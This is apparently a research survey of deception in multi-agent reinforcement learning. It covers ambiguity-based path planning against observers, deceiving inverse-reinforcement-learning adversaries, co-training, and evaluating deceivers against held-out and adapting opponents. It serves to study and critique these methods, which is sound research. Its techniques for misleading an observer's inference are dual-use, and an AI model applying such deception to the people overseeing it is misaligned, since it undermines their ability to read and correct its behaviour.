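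Suppose there are three destinations, equally likely at first. One move would leave totals of 0, −1 and −2, and the observer would give the destinations probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, with an entropy of 1.20 bits. Another move would leave totals of −1, −1 and −2, with probabilities of 42%, 42% and 16% and an entropy of 1.47 bits. If both moves make enough progress, the agent takes the second because its entropy is higher.

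Lewis and Miller found in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* that this method does badly when the agent has to learn the Q estimates by trial and error. The agent practises the direct route to each destination, so its estimates are poor along the indirect routes it ends up taking. In their alternative, the deceptive exploration ambiguity model (DEAM), the agent follows the deceptive policy during training, so it practises the routes it will take.

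The agents were tested first against a passive observer and then against a pirate. The pirate estimates the agent's destination from how far the agent's route departs from an efficient one, heads for the most likely destination, and tries to catch the agent there. Both observers are naive. The table shows the results on grid maps. In the route cost, a horizontal or vertical step counts as 1 and a diagonal step as about 1.41.

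| Agent | Observer's average probability for the real destination | Average route cost | Caught by the pirate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, goes straight to its destination | 0.74 | 60.6 | 64.5% |
| Ambiguity model with exact Q values | 0.65 | 69.7 | 57.1% |
| DEAM | 0.62 | 76.1 | 54.0% |
| Ambiguity model trained by trial and error | 0.61 | 124 | 79.5% |

DEAM reduced captures, but the pirate still caught it more than half the time, and Lewis and Miller write that they had expected a bigger improvement over the honest agent. The bottom row shows most clearly why deception should not be judged by belief alone. That agent kept the observer's belief in its real destination lowest on average, but the pirate caught it most often, because the agent wandered and the pirate overtook it. Its belief score also makes it look more deceptive than it was, since on some maps it never reached its destination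 and so never revealed it.

Lewis and Miller trace the disappointing captures to two kinds of wasted deception. Sometimes a detour made the pirate less sure of the real destination but left it as the pirate's best guess, so the pirate kept going the same way and the agent lost time. At other times the agent convinced the pirate of a false destination, but that destination lay on the pirate's way to the real one. To avoid the second mistake, an agent must account for the pirate's position, which neither DEAM nor the ambiguity model does.

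### Planning around what the adversary will do

Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, put the adversary's action directly into the deceiver's objective. Their adversary can block the agent's way by placing one obstacle. It chooses the obstacle i that makes this sum largest:

Σ over g of b(g) × J(i, g)

Here b(g) is the adversary's belief in destination g, and J(i, g) is the cost of getting to g with obstacle i in place.

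A constructed example shows why this differs from maximising entropy. An agent is going to the north gate, but the adversary thinks it may be going to either the north or the south gate. Each trip costs 10, or 20 if the adversary blocks that gate's road. If the adversary gives the north gate a probability of 90%, it expects the trip to cost 19 if it blocks the north road and 11 if it blocks the south, so it blocks the north. At 60% the expected costs are 16 and 14, and it still blocks the north. At 40% they are 14 and 16, so it blocks the south. The agent's cost stays at 20 when the probability falls from 90% to 60%, although the entropy doubles, from about 0.47 to 0.97 bits. The cost drops to 10 when the probability falls to 40%, where the entropy is the same as at 60%.

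Suttle and colleagues compared planners on two grid maps. On the first, planners designed for a passive observer mostly took the shortest path and did not deceive the adversary. On the second, these planners often made detours because of destinations that the adversary could not obstruct. The new planners tended to reach the target at lower cost if the adversary acted during a short window in which its beliefs depended heavily on the agent's position and the agent's total cost depended heavily on the adversary's obstacle. This window covered steps 1 to 5 on the first map and 19 to 30 on the second, though on the second map an older ambiguity planner was already ahead after step 26. Outside the window, the results were mixed.

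The comparison also included a conservative planner, which prepares for the worst obstacle and assumes nothing about the adversary's beliefs. During the window, the new planners beat it or came close. However, their advantage depends on the adversary forming its beliefs as they assume, from the agent's current position and an expectation that the agent travels fairly efficiently. An adversary that ignored the feint could eliminate the saving, but the conservative planner's guarantee would still hold.

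*Multi-agent Deception in Attack-Defense Stochastic Game* (Li, 2020) reports a similar advantage over a cautious benchmark, a Bayesian Nash equilibrium strategy. The defending team simulates its own actions and the attacker's over the next k steps and takes the best action it finds. It scored higher than the benchmark with less computation. A higher score against one attacker doesn't make a defender safer against an attacker who adjusts, just as always playing paper beats a script that always plays rock but not an opponent who can switch to scissors.

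### Whether ambiguity works against any observer

Lewis and Miller argue that ambiguity is more resilient than this suggests. They reason that if a move brings an agent closer to two destinations by the same amount, it can't help an observer tell the two apart, whatever recognition method the observer uses. They also cite the earlier test with human observers by Liu and colleagues.

The argument is sound for a single move if agents heading for either destination would be equally likely to make it, but the ambiguity model doesn't ensure this. It measures ambiguity by the beliefs of one modelled observer, and it rules out moves that make too little progress towards the real destination, so the route depends on that destination. The agent might take a winding northern route to A and a winding southern one to B. Each could look perfectly ambiguous to an observer who compares it with the shortest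 paths, but someone who had already seen where both routes led would know the destination.

Cao and colleagues tested the ambiguity model and DEAM against their retraining neural-network observer, which receives between 40% and 60% of each route before it predicts which of five destinations is the real one. The ambiguity model deceived the observer well at first, which they attribute to the observer having trained only on non-deceptive routes. Its deception steadily weakened over the course of 400 trips, as did DEAM's. By the final trip, the observer could identify the real destination early in the route. They attribute the ambiguity model's decline to its largely fixed path, which reveals the destination once the observer has encountered it often enough.

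The researchers then sent out pirates guided by the observer's best guess, using agents and observers taken from the experiment after 50, 200 and 400 trips. The pirates caught more agents of every type as the observer gained experience, but the increase was slower for agents using the researchers' own method, which anticipates the observer's updates.

The formal description of the task has a single true destination for the whole series of trips, which complicates reading this as a test of ambiguity. If the experiments kept to that, some of the observer's improvement may have come from learning which destination the agent always chose, rather than from working it out from the route. Changing the destination at random between trips would separate the two effects.

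Even so, the claim about any observer looks too strong. Lewis and Miller list the naive observer as a limitation of their study. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that ambiguous routes help against an observer who expects efficient travel and has little experience of the agent's methods. Such routes could still be useful to someone who makes a dangerous journey only once.

### Deceiving a fixed method of inference

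An adversary with a lot of data still follows a script if it always analyses the data in the same way. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim and colleagues gave their adversary 500 recorded runs of 500 steps each. The runs came from five simulated agents in a network, some real and some decoys. An agent could be in a normal, targeted, exploited or breached state, and could wait, defend itself or reset. The adversary used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour, and attacked the agent that seemed most important.

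Kim and colleagues tried three kinds of deception. Diversionary deception is meant to make the adversary pick any wrong agent, targeted deception to make it pick a particular decoy, and equivocal deception to make the real agent and a chosen decoy look equally important. Each has a setting that controls how much the team values deception compared with its ordinary reward. The table shows how often the adversary chose the real agent in 100 runs. These runs had only one real agent, and the adversary used a neural network to infer the rewards.

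| Kind of deception | No deception | At the setting where deception first took hold | At stronger settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversionary | 100 | 0 | 0 to 42 |
| Targeted | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Equivocal | 99 | 36 | 19 to 58 |

The team kept at least 98% of its ordinary reward at the settings in the middle column. The targeted version led the adversary to the chosen decoy in all 100 runs at every strength tested. Diversionary deception sometimes worked less well at higher settings. The adversary never found the real agent at a setting of 0.4, but found it 42 times at 0.9.

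The deception succeeded against all three inference methods in the study, which is better evidence than success against one. But the methods are similar, because each looks for rewards under which the recorded behaviour would make sense, and each relies on the same averages of how often the agents visit particular states and take particular actions. The deceiver works by changing those frequencies. An adversary that assumed the team was staging its behaviour would be a more independent test.

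The scores themselves give some idea of what such an adversary could gain. Suppose there are k equally likely candidates, and the adversary's rule finds the real one with probability h. If it instead picked at random from the candidates that its rule rejects, it would succeed with probability

(1 − h)/(k − 1)

This is better than chance whenever h is worse than chance. If there are five agents and the rule never finds the real one, the adversary would do better to discard its conclusion and guess among the other four. It would then be right 25% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

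The equivocal results suggest a much larger gain. At one setting, the adversary attacked the real agent in 19 runs and the chosen decoy in the other 81. The other three decoys generally looked unimportant, so the choice was effectively between two agents. An adversary that had learned to attack the less prominent of the two would have hit the real one about 81 times in 100. At a slightly stronger setting the split was 50 to 50, so that adversary would gain nothing by switching, although the result looks worse for the team. Kim and colleagues didn't test an adversary that expects deception and reacts to it, which they name as future work.

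## Experiments in which deceiver and adversary learn together

An adversary that learns alongside the deceiver can stop falling for a trick that would keep working against a scripted one. In co-training, the two sides play a batch of episodes, then each adjusts its policy to get more reward against what the other has just done. They repeat this for thousands or millions of episodes. A change that helps the deceiver against the adversary's last policy may therefore be useless against its next one.

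### How co-training can go in circles

A deceiver with two equally likely destinations can go straight towards the real one or feint towards the other, and the adversary can trust or distrust the first move. If each side always switches to whatever would have beaten its opponent's last policy, their policies cycle.

| Round of training | Deceiver | Adversary | Deceiver's success |
|---|---|---|---|
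| 1 | Feints | Trusts | 100% |
| 2 | Feints | Distrusts | 0% |
| 3 | Goes straight | Distrusts | 100% |
| 4 | Goes straight | Trusts | 0% |
| 5 | Feints | Trusts | 100% |

The deceiver succeeds half the time on average, as it would by tossing a coin, but its policy is completely predictable in every round. Whenever the experimenters stop training, the Bayes hit rate against the final deceiver is 100%, and the success rate they report depends on when they stopped.

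Real learning algorithms usually change a policy in small steps, so the two sides' policies may cycle with smaller swings or stop changing. If they stop changing, they may work well only against each other. For example, if the adversary never watches the northern road, the deceiver gains nothing by disguising its movements there and may never learn to.

### Physical deception

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used test called physical deception. It resembles the landmark task of Ghiya and Sycara, but the adversary learns, and the team needs only one member at the target. The team's reward rises as its closest member nears the target and falls as the adversary gets closer to it.

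The experiment compared two learning algorithms, DDPG and the newer MADDPG. Both give each agent a policy network, which chooses its actions, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward an action will bring. In DDPG, the critic receives only its own agent's observations and actions. If the adversary changes its behaviour, the same action starts to earn a different reward, and the critic has no information about the cause. MADDPG's critic also receives the other agents' observations and actions. Both algorithms need the critics only during training, so the trained agents act on their own observations.

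An agent or adversary succeeds if it gets within a small distance of the target.

| Team's algorithm | Adversary's algorithm | Team success, 2 landmarks | Adversary success, 2 landmarks | Team success, 4 landmarks | Adversary success, 4 landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% | 39.2% | 81.5% | 28.3% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% | 16.4% | 69.6% | 19.8% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% | 59.0% | 35.7% | 32.1% |
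| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% | 38.6% | 18.4% | 35.8% |

The MADDPG team learned to spread out and cover every landmark. In the DDPG team, one agent headed straight for the target and the adversary followed it, while the other agent wandered off.

The adversary's training mattered as much as the team's. Against a MADDPG team with two landmarks, the adversary reached the target 39.2% of the time if it had learned with MADDPG and 16.4% if it had learned with DDPG. An adversary that went to one of the two landmarks at random would reach the target half the time, and the learned adversary did worse than that in three of the four two-landmark pairings. The team may have actively misled it, or it may never have learned to reach landmarks reliably. Either way, a random adversary would probably have been a harder test for the team.

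Lowe and colleagues don't make clear whether the mixed pairs had trained together. If they had, every row shows a team facing the opponent it trained with. If they were paired only for the test, the two middle rows show teams facing unfamiliar opponents.

The same paper warns that agents can become strong by overfitting to a competitor and then fail when the competitor changes strategy. To reduce this risk, the researchers gave an agent an ensemble of policies and drew one at random for each episode. The next table gives the number of time steps the adversary spent at the target in the two-landmark task, averaged over 1,000 trials.

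| | Team with a single policy | Team with an ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary with a single policy | 4.25 | 4.10 |
| Adversary with an ensemble | 5.55 | 4.44 |

The team's ensemble cut the time at the target by a fifth against the ensemble adversary, but seemed to give almost no benefit against the single-policy adversary. A researcher who tested only with the weaker, single-policy adversary would have missed most of the difference between the two teams.

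Later researchers have used the task to compare learning algorithms. *Effective Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Control with Relative Entropy Regularization* (2023) reports an average return of 47.0 for its own algorithm and between −0.4 and 3.8 for three others, including MADDPG. An average return alone is hard to interpret as a measure of deception, because a team can get a high return either by deceiving well or by facing an adversary that learned badly.

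### Hidden roles

In Aitchison and colleagues' game, one red, one green and four blue players share a map. The blue players try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them, and the red player tries to find and shoot the general first. The green player earns points by harvesting trees. Players see only a few tiles around them, and only red can see which team the others belong to.

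All the players learned together in each of eight training runs. In four, red received a bonus for hiding its role, which made up roughly a quarter of its reward, and in the other four it got no bonus. The network that estimated the other players' beliefs learned from their actual predictions, but the trained red player no longer needs this network.

At the end of training, blue players gave the true roles an average probability of 0.617 ± 0.08 if red had received the bonus and 0.707 ± 0.07 if it had not. Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a blue player who knew only its own role and the size of each team would give them a probability of 0.659, and conclude that the deceptive red players left blue worse off than if it had observed nothing. The evidence for this is weak, because both 95% confidence intervals include 0.659.

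With the bonus, red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, where a loss counts as −10 and a win as +10. If no games timed out, red won about 14% of its games with the bonus, up from about 6% without it.

The belief and score results come from different opponents. The researchers measured belief during training, so those figures cover only blue players learning alongside that particular red player. For the scores, each red player faced opponents from all eight runs, including seven runs whose opponents it had not trained against. The better score is therefore some evidence of transfer, although the gain was small and appeared only at the end of training. The researchers did not train new blue players against the finished red ones.

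The green player also became steadily more deceptive, although it received no bonus for deception. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that once red began to imitate green, blue players turned hostile to any player that looked green, so green had to disguise itself to survive.

### The police officer and the robber

In *Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings*, Mareddy and Maity (2025) trained a robber to cross a 7 × 7 grid to an exit it has already chosen. A police officer watches it move and sends one unit of reinforcements to an exit at every step. The robber's goal is to arrive at its real exit with as few units there as possible. Both sides learned in the same run through deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action.

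The officer's reward limits what it can learn. If a move brings the robber closer to just one exit, the officer gains reward for reinforcing that exit and loses reward for reinforcing any other. An officer that recognized a feint would therefore lose reward for reinforcing the robber's real target. The officer also gets a bonus for ignoring exits the robber has already visited, but otherwise the reward mostly teaches it to reinforce whichever exit the robber has just moved towards, a rule that someone could have written by hand.

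The table gives the share of the learned officer's units that went to the wrong exits. The simple feint is a hand-written policy that visits one decoy and then goes to the real exit.

| Setting | Robber takes the shortest route | Robber uses the simple feint | Learned robber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two exits | 28.57% | 34.00% | 28.57% |
| Two exits, obstacles | 32.00% | 36.00% | 28.57% |
| Four exits | 57.14% | 66.00% | 44.44% |
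| Four exits, obstacles | 57.14% | 80.50% | 78.23% |
| Exits that change between episodes | 53.12% | 64.00% | 40.34% |
| Changing exits, obstacles | 52.76% | 60.22% | 72.25% |

The learned robber misled the officer more than the shortest route did in only two of the six settings, and the simple feint did better than the learned robber in five. However, these percentages make long detours look more successful than they are. A robber that takes 7 steps and draws away 2 of 7 units finds 5 at its exit, while one that takes 20 steps and draws away 10 of 20 has a better percentage but finds 10 at its exit.

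The figures are also noisy. An officer that allocates units at random between two exits should send about half of them to the wrong one, whatever the robber does. For this officer, the reported share sent to the wrong exit ranges from 39% to 52% without obstacles and from 28% to 64% with them, so differences of 10 or 20 percentage points between robbers may mean little.

These results do not fully support Mareddy and Maity's conclusion that the agents converge to equilibrium-like behaviour in every setting. They tested the robber against officers other than its training partner, and in the two-exit setting one of these officers followed a known equilibrium strategy. The learned robber drew away 26% of that officer's units, while a robber taking the shortest route drew away 24.5%, so deception gained almost nothing in the only setting with a theoretical solution for comparison. They did not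 train any officer against the finished robber.

### Why a training partner can be a weak test

An adversary that has trained against a deceiver for millions of steps may still not be the hardest opponent available. Its training taught it to beat earlier policies that the deceiver no longer uses, and the deceiver has meanwhile learned to beat the adversary.

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" in contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. Some agents learned to deceive without being rewarded for it. One kicker, for example, moved quickly left and right near the ball to fool the defender. After very long training, however, policies that did well against particular kinds of opponent failed against others, such as opponents from a run with a different random seed, the number that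 fixes a run's chance events, including the networks' starting weights. Bansal and colleagues do not quantify this failure.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a way to measure it, called joint-policy correlation. They train several pairs of agents in separate runs that differ only in the random seed. They then have every first player play with every second player, and compare the average reward of pairs that trained together, D, with the average reward of pairs that did not, O:

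proportional loss = (D − O) / D

On the smallest of three maps in a game of laser tag, pairs that had trained together earned 30.44 and pairs that had not earned 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. The loss was 62.5% on the middle map and 71.7% on the largest, where players could see less of their surroundings. The loss was only 0.3% in a game about gathering apples and 2.2% in one about reaching destinations. Lanctot and colleagues think this is because those two games need no coordination.

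None of these are deception games, and the measure would have to change before it could be used in one. It adds both players' rewards together, and in a zero-sum game that total is always zero. A researcher could use the deceiver's success rate instead, but it might be higher or lower against a new adversary than against the training partner. A new adversary has not learned the deceiver's habits, so it may be easier to fool, but it may also respond in a way the training partner never tried and defeat the deceiver immediately.

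Researchers who track only an agent's win rate against its training partner may not notice that it is getting worse against other opponents. In *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026), two agents move around a 10 × 10 grid, painting the tiles they cross and permanently locking some of them, and whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. After 8,000 training episodes, one of the agents won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. By episode 12,000 it won only 21.6%, although a random player in its place would have won about half. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout.

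In a symmetric game, two equally matched players each win about half the time whether both are good or both are bad. A win rate well above 50% doesn't necessarily mean the player is good either. In another run, Singh left the network's inputs unscaled, and the agent's recent win rate against its partner reached 97% to 100%, but it won only 12.6% of its games against the random opponent.

Singh attributes the collapse to the agents adapting so closely to each other that they could no longer handle ordinary play. That fits the results, but the collapse comes from one run of one game. When Singh replaced the partner with the random opponent in 20% of training episodes, the agent's win rate against random play averaged 77.1% over ten runs, ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%. The test used the same random opponent, so the improvement does not show that the agents would do better against a competent opponent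 they had not trained with.

### Pools, leagues and best responses

Most remedies make an agent practise against many opponents instead of one. The easiest is to keep old versions of the training partner and draw from them at random. Bansal and colleagues tried this in sumo, then had the resulting agents fight each other. Humanoids that had practised only against their partner's latest version won 25% of their matches, while those that had practised against versions from the more recent half of its history won 63%. Ants did best when they practised against versions from the whole history, winning 50% of their matches, compared with 34% for those trained only against the latest version.

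They also trained a pool of three policies together, against one another. This clearly helped the humanoids but made little difference to the ants, perhaps because ants from different runs behaved similarly. A pool of near-identical adversaries would help a deceiver just as little.

League training, which DeepMind used for its StarCraft II program AlphaStar, keeps a large population of current and past agents and selectively chooses opponents from it. Some of the agents are trained specifically to find weaknesses in the main ones. Strategies that no agent in the league has discovered can still beat its best agents.

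Policy-space response oracles, the method that Lanctot and colleagues propose, builds the population step by step. Each side begins with one policy, usually random play. The program simulates games between every pair of opposing policies and enters the average payoffs in a table. It uses the table to work out how often each side should use each of its policies, for instance by finding an equilibrium. It then trains a new policy for each side as a best response to the other side's mixture, which stays fixed during training. The new policies join the population, and the process repeats.

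In the two-destination example, suppose the population starts with a deceiver that feints and an adversary that trusts. The adversary's best response is to distrust, so the program adds that policy. The deceiver's best response to distrust is to go straight, so the program adds that too. With all four policies in the table, at equilibrium each side chooses between its two policies at random with equal probability, and no further policy can improve on this. The method therefore produces the unpredictable deceiver that simple co-training never settled on.

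A faster version of the method, which trains many policies in parallel, reduced the losses in laser tag from 34.2%, 62.5% and 71.7% to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%. In six-card poker, policy-space response oracles earned more against a set of fixed opponents than an earlier method, neural fictitious self-play, but neural fictitious self-play eventually reached lower exploitability. A deceiver from such a population may therefore exploit weak adversaries well but be more vulnerable to a strong one.

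Training a new policy for every step also takes a lot of computation. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey of the method, cites versions designed for large games and for teams, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the amount of play the method needs. Mareddy and Maity name policy-space response oracles as a next step for the robber and the officer. The officer would also need a different reward, because under the current reward the officer's best response to a feint is usually to believe it.

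## Tests of a finished policy against new opponents

Once training ends, a researcher can freeze the deceiver and change only the opponent. Held-out opponents are usually the easiest test, and opponents that adapt during play are harder. An adversary trained against the frozen policy is the hardest, because training gives it time to find the policy's weaknesses. Most evidence on these tests comes from games that have little to do with deception, but the tests work for any trained policy.

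### Held-out opponents

*Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) uses a game with a known perfect policy, so a trained player's failure can't be attributed to an unbeatable opponent. An attacker has pieces on levels 0 to K and wins by getting one of them to level K. Each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and the pieces in the other move up a level.

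A piece at level l is worth

2^−(K − l)

which is its chance of reaching the top if the defender picks sets at random. The total over all the pieces is the position's potential. If the potential starts below 1, a defender who always destroys the more valuable set will beat any attacker.

Raghu and colleagues trained defenders from a starting potential of 0.95 against an optimal attacker, which makes the two sets as equal as possible. They then tested the defenders against an attacker that makes unequal sets, with the smaller one holding between 10% and 40% of the potential. The defenders did significantly worse against this attacker, although in theory it is easier to beat.

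This is probably because an optimal attacker gives the defender little practice at the choices that matter most against a clumsier one. The surviving pieces move up a level, which doubles their value. If the attacker evenly splits pieces worth 0.95, the survivors are worth 0.95 whichever set the defender destroys. If the split is 40–60, destroying the larger set leaves 0.76, but destroying the smaller one leaves 1.14, and from there a perfect attacker always wins. The trained defenders sometimes even destroyed an empty set when the other set contained a piece.

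Across eight random seeds, defenders that had trained alongside a learning attacker did noticeably better against the uneven splits, although they had never encountered a script of that kind in training. The learning attackers were not especially strong, and in one setting they lost from positions that an attacker trained alone could win, so variety in the training opponent may have helped the defenders more than its strength did.

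### One order for every enemy in StarCraft

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), usually called SMAC, is a popular benchmark made of small battles from the computer game StarCraft II. Each learning agent controls one unit. The paper describes the enemy as the game's built-in AI, set to "very difficult".

Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, doubted this because the enemies behaved so simply. In three of the battles, they varied the difficulty level while keeping the random seed fixed, and had the team act at random. The team's rewards were identical to at least ten decimal places. When they then removed the AI player from the game, the enemies still behaved the same way. Michalski and colleagues concluded that the enemies follow a single order, placed by hand in each map file. Under this order, they march to a point, usually the team's starting position, and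 attack whatever they meet on the way.

Teams can learn tricks that suit this kind of enemy. In one battle in SMAClite, a lightweight copy of SMAC whose enemies follow the same order, two units attack a turret. One unit draws the turret's fire until the unit is almost dead, then backs away so that the turret targets the other. This works like a feint, but the turret cannot learn that the wounded unit is about to leave.

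*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single default opponent encourages algorithms to exploit its particular weaknesses. Its version of the benchmark lets researchers edit the enemy's script, draw from several scripts at random, or have a learning team control the enemy. It also includes a held-out test against scripts that teams never met in training. The paper reports that edited and mixed scripts substantially challenged widely used algorithms, and that policies transferred poorly to unseen scripts.

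*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) tests two standard algorithms in SMAX, a related benchmark. Both won nearly every battle against the default enemy, but their performance collapsed when the enemy's strategy changed. Training under varied conditions helped only partly. The algorithms won about 60% of battles under conditions they had trained on and roughly 20% under new ones. Adding a network that infers the current conditions from the history of play narrowed the gap only slightly. The conditions can include the starting distance as well as the enemy's strategy, so the new opponents may not account for the whole gap.

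A change of environment alone can make a policy perform much worse. Michalski and colleagues took teams trained in SMAClite and tested them in the original SMAC, where the enemies follow the same order but units move and attack slightly differently. The table gives average returns, on a scale where a win normally earns about 20.

| Battle | In SMAC, before training | In SMAC, after training in SMAClite | In SMAClite, after training |
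|---|---|---|---|
| Two units against a turret | 0 | 11.4 | 16.22 |
| Three ranged units against five melee units | 3.13 | 9.33 | 18.1 |
| Equal armies of eight | 3.09 | 8.96 | 20 |
| Narrow passage | 3.35 | 4.48 | 20.25 |
| Armies with a healer each | 1.87 | 6.70 | 24.63 |
| Armies with exploding units | 18.97 | 19.84 | 19.14 |

Michalski and colleagues stress that training helped in all six battles, but in five of them the teams earned much less than in the environment they had trained in. The rewards also differed in the battle with healers. In SMAClite, the team left the enemy healer alive so that the team could earn points for wounding the same enemies again, whereas SMAC deducts points when enemies heal. A researcher who changes the opponent and anything else at the same time can't tell which change caused a fall in performance.

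Training on a mixture of scripts is also different from testing on new ones. *MARPO* (Wu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compares learning algorithms on SMAC-Hard by plotting their win rates during training. A higher curve means that an algorithm wins more often against the scripts it trains against, but it does not show how the resulting team would do against a script from outside the mixture.

### Melting Pot

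Melting Pot, a benchmark that Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2021, mainly measures how well agents perform with unfamiliar ones. Researchers train a group of agents in one of its games however they like. They then put some or all of these agents in the same game with bots that DeepMind trained earlier and froze. The score is the average reward of the agents under test, excluding the bots' rewards.

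The first version had more than 80 test scenarios, which revealed weaknesses in standard learning algorithms that were not visible in their training scores. A second version, released in 2022, has more than 50 games and over 250 scenarios. In a 2023 contest built on it, several entries beat the established baselines. The contest tested cooperation with strangers, so it provides little evidence about deceiving them, but the design would suit deception experiments well because a researcher could train a deceiver against one group of adversaries and score it only against another.

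Any held-out test depends on which opponents the researcher chooses. Ten new scripts that all predict a unit's destination from its direction of movement are hardly a better test of a feint than one, and none of them will search for the deceiver's weak point.

### Scoring play against adapting opponents

The rock-paper-scissors benchmark of Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues contains 43 programs, many of which adapt during play. It measures each player's average winnings per 1,000-round match against the whole population, and its loss to whichever program does best against it. The overall score is the average winnings minus that loss.

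Uniform random play scores −9.31 overall, while "always paper" scores −1,612.7. Several learning methods found good counter-strategies, but the best hand-written programs still beat them.

In the overall score, large winnings against weak programs can offset a heavy loss to a strong one. That may suit a tournament player, but a deceiver guarding something valuable would need to look at the two scores separately.

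When the adversary adapts during a test, the deceiver's average success rate can depend heavily on the length of the match. Suppose a feint fools an adversary in each of the first five rounds, after which the adversary stops trusting it and guesses correctly half the time. The deceiver's average success rate is 75% over 10 rounds and 50.5% over 500. A plot of success by round would show the early advantage and when it ended.

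### Opponent modelling

A deceiver with a finished policy can also adapt during play. In opponent modelling, an agent uses what it has seen to work out what kind of opponent it faces and chooses its actions accordingly.

*Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2020) describes an agent that plays 25 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. Its opponent either betrays it every time or copies the agent's previous move. The agent does best by betraying the constant betrayer and cooperating with the copier, but it is not told which opponent it faces. A neural network summarises the agent's own observations, actions and rewards, and the policy uses that summary to choose the agent's next move.

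Papoudakis and Albrecht also tested the method in four simulated tasks, with separate sets of opponents for training and testing. Its returns were comparable to or higher than those of methods that had access to the opponent's observations and actions. All the opponents had fixed policies, so the tests covered recognising an opponent but not keeping up with one that changes.

Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, first learn how good each action is against each known opponent. During play, their agent estimates which opponent it faces and weights these values accordingly:

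value of action a = Σ over j of P(opponent j | what the agent has seen) × Q_j(a)

Here Q_j(a) is the expected return from action a against opponent j. For the deceiver with two destinations, a feint succeeds against an adversary that trusts first moves, and going straight succeeds against one that distrusts them. If the deceiver thinks there is a 70% chance that the adversary trusts first moves, a feint has an expected return of 0.7 and going straight 0.3. If the adversary then ignores a few feints, that probability drops and going straight becomes the better choice.

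In a simple soccer game, Smith and colleagues tested a version of this method on 860 different mixtures of five frozen opponents. It did slightly better than a policy trained with the same amount of experience directly on an equal mixture of the five. The method chooses actions as if its current belief about the opponent will not change, so it does not use feints to test how the adversary reacts. It can also fail if the real opponent is not on its list, because it still divides all the probability among the listed opponents.

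Having a good reply to each opponent is a weaker achievement than having one policy that works against all of them. Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *SLICR*, express the difference in formal logic, with the example of a ship that must reach a port without meeting a pirate when neither can see the other. No single plan for the ship works against every pirate, because a pirate could be waiting on whatever route the ship takes. The claim that each pirate can be beaten by some plan is weaker, because the ship's plan can depend on the pirate's.

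Opponent modelling aims at the less demanding goal, and the agent has to identify its opponent in time to respond. Rafieioskouei and colleagues tested their method on games including an extension of SMAC-Hard, with opponents built by learning algorithms. They report a best-case improvement of 90% over an opponent-modelling baseline.

An agent that recognises a change also needs another strategy to switch to. Jo, Lee and Han (2026), in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents in a cooperative game where matching on A, B or C earned 8, 7 or 6 points. After the agents had learned this game, they changed the rewards to 6, 7 and 8 and continued training. Two standard algorithms failed to switch to C, whereas an algorithm that had kept track of the second- and third-best choices switched quickly. A deceiver that has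 learned only its best feint could likewise fail to switch when that feint stops working.

### When both sides adapt

If the opponent learns, the deceiver can also choose moves to influence what the opponent learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. The player who exploited follow-the-leader by alternating between two moves did this, as did Cao and colleagues' deceiver, which anticipated how its observer would retrain.

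The best-known general method comes from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2018). An ordinary learner looks for a policy π that does well against the opponent's current policy σ. Their learner instead tries to increase

u(π, σ + Δσ)

where Δσ is the opponent's next learning step. That step depends on π, so the learner can prefer policies that push the opponent in a useful direction.

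Two such learners came to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by copying each other's moves, while ordinary learners did not. In repeated matching pennies, they settled on the equilibrium, in which each side plays its two moves equally often. That game has the same structure as the two-destination example, so mutual shaping led to an unpredictable deceiver rather than a trick that kept working.

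More generally, if both players in a two-player zero-sum game are no-regret learners, their average policies over time approach an equilibrium. Their current policies may still cycle, as in co-training, so the guarantee does not cover the deceiver's policy at any one moment. Guarantees are weaker for games with more than two players or partly shared interests.

These results do not establish how a neural-network deceiver would perform against an observer that learns during the test. Papoudakis and Albrecht use fixed opponents, and the study by Kim and colleagues does not focus on opponents that learn at the same time.

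### Training an adversary afterwards

Training a new adversary after the deceiver's policy is finished makes the search for weaknesses part of the experiment. Because the deceiver's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary learning problem, as Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2023) explain in *Imitating Opponent to Win*.

1. Freeze the deceiver's policy. If it makes random choices, freeze the probabilities and let it keep drawing at random.
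2. Train several adversaries against it, using different random seeds and more than one learning algorithm.
3. Save each adversary at several points in its training and measure how badly the deceiver does against it.
4. Plot the deceiver's worst result against the amount of training the adversaries have had.
5. Test the most successful adversary again on fresh episodes.

The fresh episodes matter because the best of many noisy scores is probably partly luck.

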